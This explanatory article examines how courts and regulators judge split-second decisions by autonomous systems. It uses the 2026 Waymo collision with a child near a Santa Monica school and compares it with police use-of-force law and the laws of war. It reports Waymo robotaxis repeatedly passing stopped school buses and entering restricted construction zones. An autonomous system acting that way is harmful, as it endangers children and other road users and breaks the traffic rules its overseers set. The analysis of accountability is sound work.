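# Judging split-second decisions by autonomous systems after the fact

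## What is being judged when a machine has a second to act?

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task, such as driving a car or attacking a target, without a person directing each step. Some of its decisions are split-second, meaning they must be made within a few seconds or less, with no time for deliberation. When one of them ends in injury or death, courts, regulators and accident investigators later have to decide whether the conduct was acceptable and who is responsible for it. Judges have long done this for people, chiefly police officers, soldiers and drivers in an emergency, and they allow for how little a person under pressure can see and weigh in a second. Machines have different limits, and there is no settled standard for judging them yet.

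### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, let out a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car then turned left onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, moved towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary statement released on 3 March by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal transport accident investigator. The NTSB relied partly on video from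 the school and the car.

Waymo had already reported, in *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company also said that its model, software that estimates how a fully attentive human driver would react, showed that such a driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy it does at 6 mph, because the energy rises with the square of the speed. Both impact speeds are Waymo's own figures, and the NTSB has not published any.

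The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, opened an investigation on 28 January. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency wanted to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. It also planned to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits.

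Waymo is asking whether a good driver could have done better in the last second, after the girl stepped out in front of a car doing 17 mph. NHTSA is asking about the approach, including whether the car should have been doing 17 mph beside that queue at all. Waymo compares the car with a model of a human driver in "this same situation", so the model driver starts with the car's speed and position. The comparison therefore cannot show that the speed was right, however well the car performs.

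A rough calculation suggests that approaching 2 mph slower could have prevented the collision. Under steady braking, v² = u² − 2ad, where u is the starting speed, v the speed after braking over a distance d, and a the rate of braking. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 6² = 253. For a car starting at 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 15² = 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached the girl. The calculation relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed and does not account for the different point in her run at which a slower car would have met the girl.

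The car's speed of 17 mph was below the limit at the crash site, which the NTSB places in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car was probably over the limit moments earlier. At 17 mph a car covers about 25 feet a second, so this one left the slower zone roughly two seconds before the impact. But it had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been gaining speed. Going from 15 to 17 mph in about a second takes only gentle acceleration, so the car may have been within the limit when it left the slower zone. The published facts are consistent with either account, but the car's speed log should settle the matter. Newton also reports that the NTSB found no reckless behaviour, but the board's preliminary statement contains no such finding.

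In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles, says that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in a school zone, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. This is a fair point against anyone who assumes that an ordinary driver would have crept past. But Riggs is comparing the car with what drivers commonly do, and "appropriate caution" may well require more than that.

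Neither federal investigation appears to have reached a finding since March. The NTSB's statement still describes all aspects of the crash as under investigation. A Reuters story of 9 November, carried by Claims Journal as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentions the NHTSA investigation but gives no outcome.

### Three points of choice

The car's actions in the last second depended on decisions that people had made long before, with plenty of time to think. It helps to judge three things separately: design and training, the decision to deploy, and the car's response in the moment. NHTSA's questions to Waymo, as they appear in the company's reply, cover all three.

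Design and training determine how the system recognises a child, how it identifies school zones, how fast it drives beside a line of stopped cars and how hard it brakes. NHTSA asked how Waymo maps school zones and determines the speed limit in each, and how its cars detect and classify children, individually and in groups. It also asked about every relevant design change in the previous three years.

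Deployment is the decision to run the system in a particular place at a particular time. Somebody at Waymo, or a rule approved there, allowed a car to drop off a passenger outside a school at 8:30 on a school day. NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had driven through a school zone and how many times it had picked up or dropped off a passenger in one.

For the moment itself, NHTSA asked for video from the 30 seconds before contact, the paths the system had planned, the movements it had predicted for other road users, and a brief explanation of its decision-making. The event took only one or two seconds, so 30 seconds of video would also cover the approach.

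A human driver makes most of these choices personally. The person who brakes also picked the speed and the street, and nobody designed the driver's reflexes. With a robotaxi, different people make these choices in different years. The car's response in the moment still matters, even though the car was carrying out its design. Modern driving systems learn much of their behaviour from data, so their engineers did not write out a response to this girl in this gap, and what the car did there is some of the best evidence of how its design works in practice.

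A dispute in Austin, Texas, shows that the decision to deploy a system can be judged separately from its design. The Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and in November 2025 it asked the company to stop operating during the hours when pupils get on and off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped or planned to, and separately whether it had a software fix. A district spokesman told CBS News, in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, that Waymo "refused to cease operations" during those hours, and that a 20th citation had followed the software updates of 17 November. Waymo had a reason to keep driving if it trusted its fix. Whether that trust was justified depends on what the company knew in November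 2025, and can be judged without a theory of what any car should have done in a given second.

Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the school-bus violations had happened after the company said the fix was in place. That same month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The department said that three cars had driven into restricted construction zones on separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic, as The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* recounts. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, but the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

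### The machines and the people around them

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale set by SAE International, an engineering body, which means that within specific areas or conditions it does all the driving and handles its own failures without a human having to take over. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some warships carry guns that can do this against incoming missiles, when a sailor would be too slow.

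A supervisor is a person who oversees a machine in use and is expected to step in, such as a safety driver behind the wheel of a test car or the operator of a weapon. The Santa Monica car had no supervisor on board, but it did have remote assistance, which the NTSB defines as information or advice from a human elsewhere. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 after the crash and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, but the preliminary account does not describe the agent as playing any part in the collision.

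Remote staff can affect how a car's decision should be judged. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi answered "No" to a prompt from a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026, and the car then drove past a school bus with its stop arms out. No crash followed, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. The agent did not brake the car, but the answer came just before the violation, so it is hard to describe the episode as the machine's choice alone.

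The developer is the organisation that designs, trains and tests the system. Waymo both develops and operates its system, so one company is responsible for design and deployment. With weapons, an arms manufacturer usually develops the system, a state buys it and a commander decides when to switch it on, so each can blame the others when something goes wrong.

### The basic legal ideas

Investigators can judge a decision in two ways. An ex ante judgment relies only on what the decision-maker could have known before the outcome, while an ex post judgment takes the outcome into account. The girl in Santa Monica had minor injuries. If she had struck her head and died, the ex ante judgment of the car's conduct would be the same, but the ex post judgment would be far harsher.

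What somebody could have known depends on which choice is being judged. Nobody could have known about this particular girl until she came into view, so surprise is a good excuse for what happened in the last second. It is a poor excuse for the design, because the engineers certainly knew, as every driving instructor does, that children run out between stopped cars. Whoever allowed the drop-off could also have known that children arrive at school at 8:30.

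Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts compare the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, and in principle they judge it ex ante, by what could have been known before the harm occurred. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A person is careless to omit a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Driving past the queue at 15 mph instead of 17 would have added about half a second per hundred feet, against a small chance of killing a child. That precaution seems worth taking outside a school at drop-off time. But applying the same reasoning to every parked car in a city at every hour would bring traffic close to a standstill, so what counts as reasonable care depends heavily on the time and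 place.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. American product law applies it to manufacturers that sell defective products, but an injured person still has to prove the defect. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, rather than a manufacturing fault or a missing warning, that makes the product unacceptably dangerous under the law. Many courts ask whether a practical alternative design would have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. Some, including California's, also let a jury ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Comparing costs and risks uses much of the same reasoning as negligence but applies it to the product. In a case like Santa Monica, the alternative might be software that drives more slowly past stopped cars near a school, and excellent braking would not by itself defeat the claim. The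 issue would also extend beyond one car, since NHTSA put the number running the same generation of Waymo's system at about 3,067.

How these ideas apply depends on who is judging. In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment and must prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. The defendant must be a person or a company, not the car. In a civil case, the injured person seeks compensation and generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The victim's own conduct can also count. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that Santa Monica police said early on that the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard. A civil court might reduce damages for that, though American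 courts generally expect a nine-year-old to show only the care of a child that age. For a regulator, the same fact is a reason to expect more care from cars near schools, because children there may cross in the wrong place.

Regulators mainly decide what should happen next. NHTSA decides whether a vehicle has a safety defect that needs a recall, and a state agency decides whether a company keeps its permission to operate. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can make neither of those decisions, and federal law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. An investigation can therefore end without anyone deciding who was to blame. *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a note by the law firm Husch Blackwell, describes how NHTSA spent 14 months investigating 22 earlier incidents involving Waymo's cars, 17 of them collisions, and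 closed the case after the company had recalled its software.

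## How does American law judge a police officer's split-second use of force?

American courts have judged police shootings under the same constitutional test since the 1980s. Some used to look only at the last moment before the shot, much as Waymo's comparison with a model driver starts from the car's speed and position in the final second. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in 2025, but it did not decide how courts should treat cases where an officer's own earlier choices helped create the danger.

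The test comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Shooting someone to stop them counts as a seizure. The injured person, or the family if the person has died, can bring a civil suit against the officer for damages under a federal statute known as Section 1983. Prosecutors normally charge officers with crimes under state law, which has its own defences.

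### Garner and Graham

In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court limited the use of deadly force against fleeing suspects. A Memphis officer had shot fifteen-year-old Edward Garner as he climbed a fence to escape after a burglary. The officer was reasonably sure that Garner was unarmed, but Tennessee followed an old common-law rule that let police use any force needed to stop a fleeing felon. The Court held that this was unconstitutional when the suspect posed no danger, even if the suspect would otherwise escape. To shoot a fleeing suspect, an officer must have probable cause (good factual grounds, short of certainty) to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. The officer should also give a warning where feasible.

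*Graham v. Connor* (1989) extended the Fourth Amendment test to all force used in arrests and stops. Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. Graham saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the friend's car. Police handcuffed Graham, who had committed no crime, and he came away with a broken foot and other injuries. The lower courts had considered whether the officers acted "maliciously and sadistically". The Supreme Court said courts should instead ask whether the force was objectively reasonable, and named three factors to weigh: how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether the suspect was resisting arrest or trying to flee.

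Under *Graham*, judges must assess force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". They must also allow for the "split-second judgments" police often make in circumstances that are "tense, uncertain, and rapidly evolving". The Court had frightened and hurried people in mind, so this allowance does not automatically apply to a police robot.

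The test is objective because the officer's motives do not count. An officer who fires out of hatred has not violated the Fourth Amendment if a reasonable officer would also have fired, and good intentions do not excuse a shot that no reasonable officer would have taken. But judges apply the test to the facts the officer knew. Shooting a man who is pointing a phone may be lawful if a reasonable officer, in that light and at that distance, would have mistaken the phone for a gun. If an officer shoots someone who looks harmless and then finds a pistol under the victim's coat, the pistol cannot justify the shot, because the officer did not know about it.

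The test allows only for the stress that this imaginary reasonable officer would feel, so an officer who panics more easily than most gets no extra allowance. *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* (2026), a commentary in a psychiatry journal, cites research linking stronger stress reactions to a higher risk of using force.

### The five seconds in Barnes v. Felix

On 28 April 2016, Texas officer Roberto Felix Jr. heard a radio alert about a Toyota Corolla with unpaid tolls and stopped it on a highway outside Houston. The driver, 24-year-old Ashtian Barnes, said he did not have his licence with him and that the car was a rental in his girlfriend's name. He rummaged through some papers, and Felix told him several times to stop "digging around". Felix also said he smelled marijuana.

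A dashboard camera recorded what came next, and *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fomby and Fomby, 2026), written by the lawyers for Barnes's mother, reproduces the trial court's timeline. At about 2:45:43 p.m. Felix asked Barnes to get out. Five seconds later the car's taillights came on, and about a second after that Felix drew his gun as the car began to move. He jumped onto the doorsill and twice shouted at Barnes not to move. His head was above the roof, so he could not see inside, but he fired two shots into the car, the first at about 2:45:52, about two seconds after he stepped onto the doorsill. The car stopped two seconds later, about five seconds after it first moved, and Barnes died at the scene.

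The trial court and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered only those two seconds because they were applying the Fifth Circuit's "moment-of-threat" rule. Under that rule, judges asked whether the officer was in danger at the moment that led to the shooting and ignored everything before it. This largely decided the case, because anyone clinging to the side of an accelerating car is in danger. Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the appeals court's opinion in 2024, along with a separate opinion criticizing the rule he had applied. He said he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered the earlier events.

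In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that judges must consider the "totality of the circumstances", an inquiry that "has no time limit". The moment of the shooting will often matter most, since the decision to shoot is under review. But a judge who has "put on chronological blinders" cannot tell how a reasonable officer would have understood that moment. Earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look threatening or innocent, so considering them may help either side.

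Kagan's main example, *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), favoured the police. A driver fled a traffic stop and led as many as six police cars on a chase of more than five minutes, at times above 100 mph. After his car hit a cruiser and nearly stopped, he spun his wheels and put the car into reverse, and an officer shot into it. Although the car was nearly stationary when the police fired, the Supreme Court upheld the shooting because the chase had shown how he would drive if he got away.

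In *Plumhoff*, the judges used earlier events as evidence of the threat. A separate argument uses them as evidence of the officer's own fault, which lawyers call officer-created danger or officer-created jeopardy. Felix put himself in danger by stepping onto the doorsill, and his lawyers argued that an officer does not lose the right to self-defence because of an earlier mistake. The Court declined to rule on this issue because the lower courts had never considered it. It had also left the issue open in *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* (2017).

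The same issue arises with the Waymo car in Santa Monica. Its 17 mph approach past the queue is comparable to Felix's step onto the doorsill, and its braking is comparable to his shots. If judges use earlier events only to understand the final threat, they may never ask whether the approach itself was careless. The European Court of Human Rights has gone further than the American courts by ruling on how the authorities planned an armed operation as well as on the shooting.

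Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the decision but wrote a separate opinion, joined by three other justices, about the dangers of traffic stops. He described an officer's options when a driver pulls away. Letting the driver go may leave a dangerous person on the road and encourage others to flee. A chase can kill, and more than 500 bystanders reportedly died in police chases from 2017 through 2022. Shooting at the tyres often fails and can cause a crash, while jumping onto the car or reaching into it endangers the officer. Kavanaugh concluded that none of the options is "particularly good or safe" and that judges must appreciate this, but he did not say that Felix's shots were reasonable.

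### What changed in the lower courts

The case went back to the Fifth Circuit, and Felix won again. Higginbotham (2025), in *Barnes v. Felix*, held on 18 September that the shooting was reasonable even on the wider view, relying heavily on Kavanaugh's opinion. He wrote that Barnes had ignored an order and was about to drive into the fast lane of a busy toll road, which left Felix with a split-second decision "between only bad options". He reasoned that Felix could at least hang on and order Barnes to stop, and that Felix "did exactly what he was trained to do". Because Higginbotham found the step onto the doorsill reasonable, he did not have to decide what would follow from an unreasonable one.

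Higginbotham's use of *Plumhoff* is the weakest part of the ruling. In that case the Supreme Court said that the driver was "intent on resuming" his flight and would "again" pose a deadly threat to others. Higginbotham quoted the passage but replaced the words "resuming his" and "once again" with ellipses. Those words mattered because the driver in *Plumhoff* had just spent five minutes showing how dangerous he was. Barnes had done nothing of the kind before his car started to move. He might have driven off at 100 mph or at an ordinary speed.

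The judge noted in a footnote that police later found a loaded handgun under Barnes's seat. Readers find this sort of fact hard to disregard, but Felix did not know about the gun when he fired. Under *Graham* it therefore cannot count in his favor, and the judge did not base his conclusion on it.

Fomby and Fomby complained that Higginbotham had reversed the conclusion he announced in 2024, although nothing in the case had changed. They also wrote that both sides had told the court it was not well placed to decide the matter, and that it went ahead without full briefs or argument. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank that had supported the family, described the court as "intent on blocking the courthouse doors". This is a serious criticism, because judges may end a case before trial only if there is no genuine dispute about an important fact, and reasonable jurors could surely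 have disagreed about how great a threat Barnes posed. No Fifth Circuit judge asked for a vote on rehearing the case, according to the court's order of 14 November 2025 (in Fomby and Fomby, 2026, *Supplemental Appendix*). On 27 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) declined to hear the family's second petition, but that does not mean the justices approved of the ruling.

The Supreme Court also told the Eighth Circuit to reconsider a 2024 ruling in light of *Barnes*. The Eighth Circuit had ruled against a Minneapolis policeman named Bauer, who had fired a projectile launcher at a man named Marks. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that the court ruled against Bauer again and explained that it had never used the moment-of-threat rule. In both cases, the outcome stayed the same under the wider test.

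Wallentine (2025), in *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects 5th Circuit's 'Moment-of-Threat' Rule*, calls *Barnes* "simply not a watershed decision". Wallentine, a former police chief who writes for Lexipol, which supplies policies to police departments, points out that most officers already trained under the wider standard. The two remands support his view so far. But judges can no longer end a lawsuit without anyone examining the minutes before the shot, as the old rule allowed.

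Federal appeals courts still disagree about how to treat danger that an officer helped create. Before *Barnes*, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that bad tactics alone do not violate the Fourth Amendment but are among the circumstances a court should consider, while the Fourth Circuit treated an officer's part in creating the danger as irrelevant. The Tenth Circuit considers whether an officer's reckless or deliberate conduct contributed to the need for force. After *Barnes*, courts cannot ignore everything that came before the shot, but they might still exclude the officer's own mistakes.

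Courts also disagree about how finely to divide the final seconds. In April 2020, Los Angeles officer Toni McBride fired six shots in six seconds at Daniel Hernandez, who had walked towards her with a knife and ignored her orders to drop it. The Ninth Circuit accepted the first four shots. By six votes to five, it held that a jury could find the last two excessive, because Hernandez had fallen and McBride should have reassessed him during a one-second pause. The dissenters thought this expected far too much. Judge Patrick Bumatay objected that judges can rewind and pause a video while "real life isn't in slow motion", according to the Los Angeles Times story *Supreme Court Says Former Los Angeles Police Officer May be Sued* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court's 22 June *Order List* (2026) shows that the justices left the ruling in place, though Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would have heard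 the city's appeal.

*Plumhoff* also held that officers who may lawfully shoot need not stop until the threat has ended. In the Hernandez case, the judges were in effect arguing about who bears the risk while the officer finds out whether the threat has ended. An officer can see a man fall within a second, but may need longer to understand it and stop firing.

### Qualified immunity

An officer whose use of force violated the Fourth Amendment may still not have to pay damages. Qualified immunity protects the officer unless the person suing shows that the force was unconstitutional and that this was "clearly established" at the time, meaning that existing law made it clear enough for any reasonable officer to know. Courts often look for an earlier decision on similar facts. Higginbotham quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the doctrine protects "all but the plainly incompetent or those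 who knowingly violate the law".

*Graham* protects officers who make reasonable mistakes about the facts, such as taking a phone for a gun, and qualified immunity protects those who make reasonable mistakes about the law. An officer can benefit from both in the same lawsuit. Felix needed only the first, because the Fifth Circuit found no violation and so did not decide whether he had qualified immunity. The family's claims against Harris County also failed because the court found no violation. Counties and cities do not have qualified immunity, but they are liable only if their policy or custom caused a violation.

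In McBride's case, the Ninth Circuit found that the law had for more than a decade clearly barred officers from continuing to shoot a suspect they had wounded once the suspect was on the ground, unless there was some sign of a continuing threat. This finding allowed a dispute about one second to go to a jury.

The Supreme Court has since been strict about what counts as clear. In *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), a Vermont officer had used a wristlock to move a protester. The legal news site SCOTUSblog reports that the appeals court relied on its own 2004 decision about the arrest of anti-abortion protesters, which it thought put officers on notice. The justices reversed, finding that reasonable officials would not have read the law as forbidding a "routine wristlock". Bloomberg Government's *Justices Reverse Appeals Court on Qualified Immunity for Officer* reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote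 in dissent that the Court had made the doctrine an "absolute shield" for police. In *Smith v. Scott* (2026), the Court then ordered the Ninth Circuit to reconsider another case in light of *Zorn*.

Qualified immunity is meant to give officials fair warning of what the law forbids, however long they had to act. Moving a protester is not a split-second decision, but the officer in *Zorn* therefore did not need to show that it was.

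### Does the law defer too much?

Critics of *Graham* say that its hypothetical reasonable officer is too much like real officers. Obasogie and Newman, in a 2019 article in the *Cornell Law Review*, argued that judges take their idea of excessive force largely from the police. Higginbotham's remark about Felix's training is an example. If the training was poor, following it closely is a weak defence. But police practice can also support a stricter rule, as in *Garner*, where the Court drew on the policies of departments that had already forbidden officers to shoot harmless suspects who ran.

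Critics also complain that an officer can rush into danger and then use that danger to justify shooting. Nahmod (2025), in *Supreme Court Adopts "Totality of Circumstances" Approach*, argues that courts should at least weigh the officer's part in creating the threat. Others want larger changes. Police1's *SCOTUS year in review* describes a 2021 article by the law professor Cynthia Lee proposing a longer time frame for judging deadly force, and a later article proposing that force be presumed unreasonable until the officer shows otherwise.

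Terrence Dwyer, the retired New York state trooper who wrote the Police1 review, objects that such a presumption would expose officers to liability for good-faith decisions under pressure. Some judges fear that officers would respond by holding back. In *Ramirez v. Granado* (2026), the Fifth Circuit voted nine to eight against rehearing a case in which it had denied an officer immunity. Judge Andrew Oldham wrote in dissent that the man who died had jumped out of a car with a gun in his hand after a high-speed chase and a drive-by shooting. Judge James Ho, also dissenting, warned that officers who cannot predict the rules will "stand by and watch". Ho gave no figures, but his worry is reasonable, because an officer who hesitates may die or fail to protect someone else.

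Nahmod replies that qualified immunity already protects officers who make hard decisions quickly, so courts can be stricter about what the Constitution requires. This is a good answer to concerns about financial liability, since immunity is difficult to overcome. It offers less help to an officer who fears a long lawsuit or has to decide in the street whether to move closer.

Judging officers on their earlier tactics can avoid the dispute when they had time to choose those tactics, as when an officer spends ten minutes deciding how to approach an armed man. It helps less with Felix, who stepped onto the doorsill about a second after the car began to move, according to the dashcam timeline. The people who trained him and wrote his department's rules on moving cars had time to think, but a lawsuit against the officer gives a court little reason to examine their choices.

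### California's necessity test

States can set stricter rules than the Constitution does, and California has done so since 1 January 2020. Its Penal Code allows an officer to use deadly force only when the officer reasonably believes it is necessary to defend someone against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to stop a fleeing person suspected of a felony that caused or threatened death or serious injury. In the second case, the officer must also reasonably believe that the person will kill or seriously injure someone unless caught immediately. Fear of future harm, however great, does not make a threat imminent. Officers must use other resources and techniques when that is reasonably safe and feasible.

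The California statute also answers the question that the Supreme Court left open. It defines the totality of the circumstances to include both the officer's and the suspect's conduct leading up to the use of deadly force. California's Supreme Court had already ruled in *Hayes v. County of San Diego* (2013) that an officer's tactics before a shooting can count in civil negligence claims.

The statute keeps much of *Graham*. Courts still judge from the position of a reasonable officer, without hindsight, and allow for the officer's need to decide quickly. An officer making an arrest does not have to retreat because a suspect resists. The statute also does not change the Fourth Amendment, so courts still apply the federal test in a federal lawsuit over a California shooting, such as the one against McBride.

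Felix would have had a harder case under California's rule. He had stopped Barnes over unpaid tolls, not a violent felony, so he could not have justified the shots as a way to prevent an escape. He would have had to show an imminent danger to himself on the doorsill or to other people on the road. The court would then have had to consider why he was on the doorsill, and whether he could safely have let the car go and traced Barnes through the rental company.

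## How does the law judge soldiers who act in seconds?

A soldier at a checkpoint may have no more time to decide than a police officer at a traffic stop, and under the laws of war, judges must also put hindsight aside. But the leading case concerns a general who had weeks to decide. Its rule protects people who act on incomplete information, whether or not they are in a hurry.

### The burning of Finnmark

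In the autumn of 1944 General Lothar Rendulic commanded a German army retreating from Finland into Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province, with Soviet troops behind it. His soldiers moved the inhabitants out and destroyed houses, bridges, roads, ports and telephone lines. The Soviet army never followed in strength. A general who later entered Finnmark testified that the last contact, between patrols, came on 6 November and that the German rear guard was about three weeks ahead of him, according to the trial transcript in Harvard Law School's Nuremberg collection.

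An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals in the Hostages Trial. One charge against him was the wanton destruction of Finnmark. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently require it. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the danger had not existed, but they acquitted him on this charge in February 1948. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) records that they felt obliged to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

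Rendulic knew that good Soviet troops were pursuing him and that they had two or three land routes and ships to land men behind him. The cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible, and Germany had just recalled four of his divisions, about half his strength. The judges also noted that gun emplacements and foxholes were still visible in the province, which suggested that the Germans had really expected an attack.

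Under what lawyers call the Rendulic rule, a court judges a commander on the facts as they appeared at the time, even if they turned out to be false. The rule covers mistakes about facts but does not change what the law requires. The same judges rejected military necessity as a general excuse for killing civilians, and said that armies must obey the law "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war". Rendulic could plead necessity for the destruction in Finnmark only because the Hague rule on property makes an exception for necessity. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes and sentenced him to 20 years.

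The acquittal shocked Norwegians. Sixteen months earlier, another Nuremberg court had convicted Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, partly for ordering the same destruction. Jodl had passed on Hitler's order to burn the houses, which makes it harder to see the burning as Rendulic's own honest assessment of the danger. The rule is now more widely accepted than the court's application of it to Rendulic.

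### What an attacker must do first

The main modern rules on protecting civilians from attack are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, although many of its core rules bind every state as customary law. The text, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross as *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, sets three main requirements.

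The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. The Protocol forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It sets no ratio between the two. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the number of deaths does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful. A commander who bombs an arms depot after careful checks has not broken the rule merely because ten people were hiding inside. Shelling a crowded market to hit a single truck does break it, even if by luck the shells kill nobody.

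Those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions before and during it. They must do "everything feasible" to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Canada, Germany and Britain have declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A sentry with two seconds can check very little, so most of this duty falls on people with more time, such as headquarters staff who have two days and can send a drone to look.

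Several states also made declarations about information when they joined, which are listed in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). Germany's declaration rules out judgment "on the basis of hindsight", and Canada's rules out the use of information that came to light later. The declarations differ on how hard a commander must look for information. Austria refers to what is "actually available" at the time, Britain to what is "reasonably available", and Belgium to what was available and feasible for the commander to obtain. A commander who never asked for the drone pictures would do better under Austria's wording than under Belgium's.

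The best-known judicial test comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), a case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years, while they sniped at and shelled the city's inhabitants. The judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made sensible use of the information at hand, could have expected an attack to cause excessive civilian casualties. If so, the attack was disproportionate and therefore unlawful.

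One of the attacks hit a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja in June 1993. The judges considered what harm the attackers could expect when they planned to shell a crowd that included many children, and found it clearly excessive, although about half the victims were soldiers. They sentenced Galić to 20 years, and the appeal judges raised this to life.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

A mistake is honest if the person really held the false belief, and reasonable if a sensible person in the same position could have made it. The Rendulic judgment focuses mainly on honesty and the Galić judgment mainly on reasonableness, and which test a court applies can decide the case.

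Suppose a sentry at dusk sees a man step out of a doorway 60 metres away with a long tube on his shoulder, pointing at the guard post. The sentry takes it for a rocket launcher and fires within two seconds. The man was a plumber carrying a pipe. If fighters had attacked from that street that morning and the sentry had no other information, the mistake was honest and reasonable, and almost any court would acquit.

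The case changes if the sentry had heard on the radio ten minutes earlier that plumbers were working in that street, and then forgot. The belief is just as honest, but a reasonable sentry would have remembered the message and looked again. In a last version, the sentry remembers the message, thinks the man could be either a plumber or a fighter, and shoots anyway. That sentry knowingly risked another person's life and made no mistake of fact.

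The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is lenient towards the forgetful sentry. It defines intentionally directing attacks against civilians as a war crime. Under Article 30, a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge, and knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused only if it removes the mental element the crime requires, but the article does not say that the mistake must be reasonable. The sentry meant to shoot a fighter and so lacked the intent to attack a civilian. The forgotten message still matters as evidence, because judges are less likely to believe that a mistake was sincere if it was absurd.

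The law is less clear about the sentry who gambles. The ICTY treated recklessness, which means accepting the possibility of a bad result, as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The Case Matrix Network, an online legal resource on international crimes, says recklessness may not be enough under the Rome Statute's rule on attacking protected buildings. The same argument could clear the sentry of attacking civilians, although lawyers disagree about how much certainty that crime requires.

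Disproportionate attacks are also harder to prosecute under the Rome Statute than to condemn under the Protocol, because the Statute requires that the attacker knew the civilian harm would be "clearly" excessive. Believing that the law permits such an attack is generally no defence.

The judges in Galić would have convicted the gambler, but they left the forgetful sentry's position unclear. They said that "mere negligence" is not enough, but also that prosecutors must show the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victim was a civilian. Someone who should have been aware but wasn't is usually just negligent. The ICTY's own digest, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), includes only "aware" in the requirement. Since the judgment explicitly excludes negligence, forgetting a radio message should probably not make someone a war criminal.

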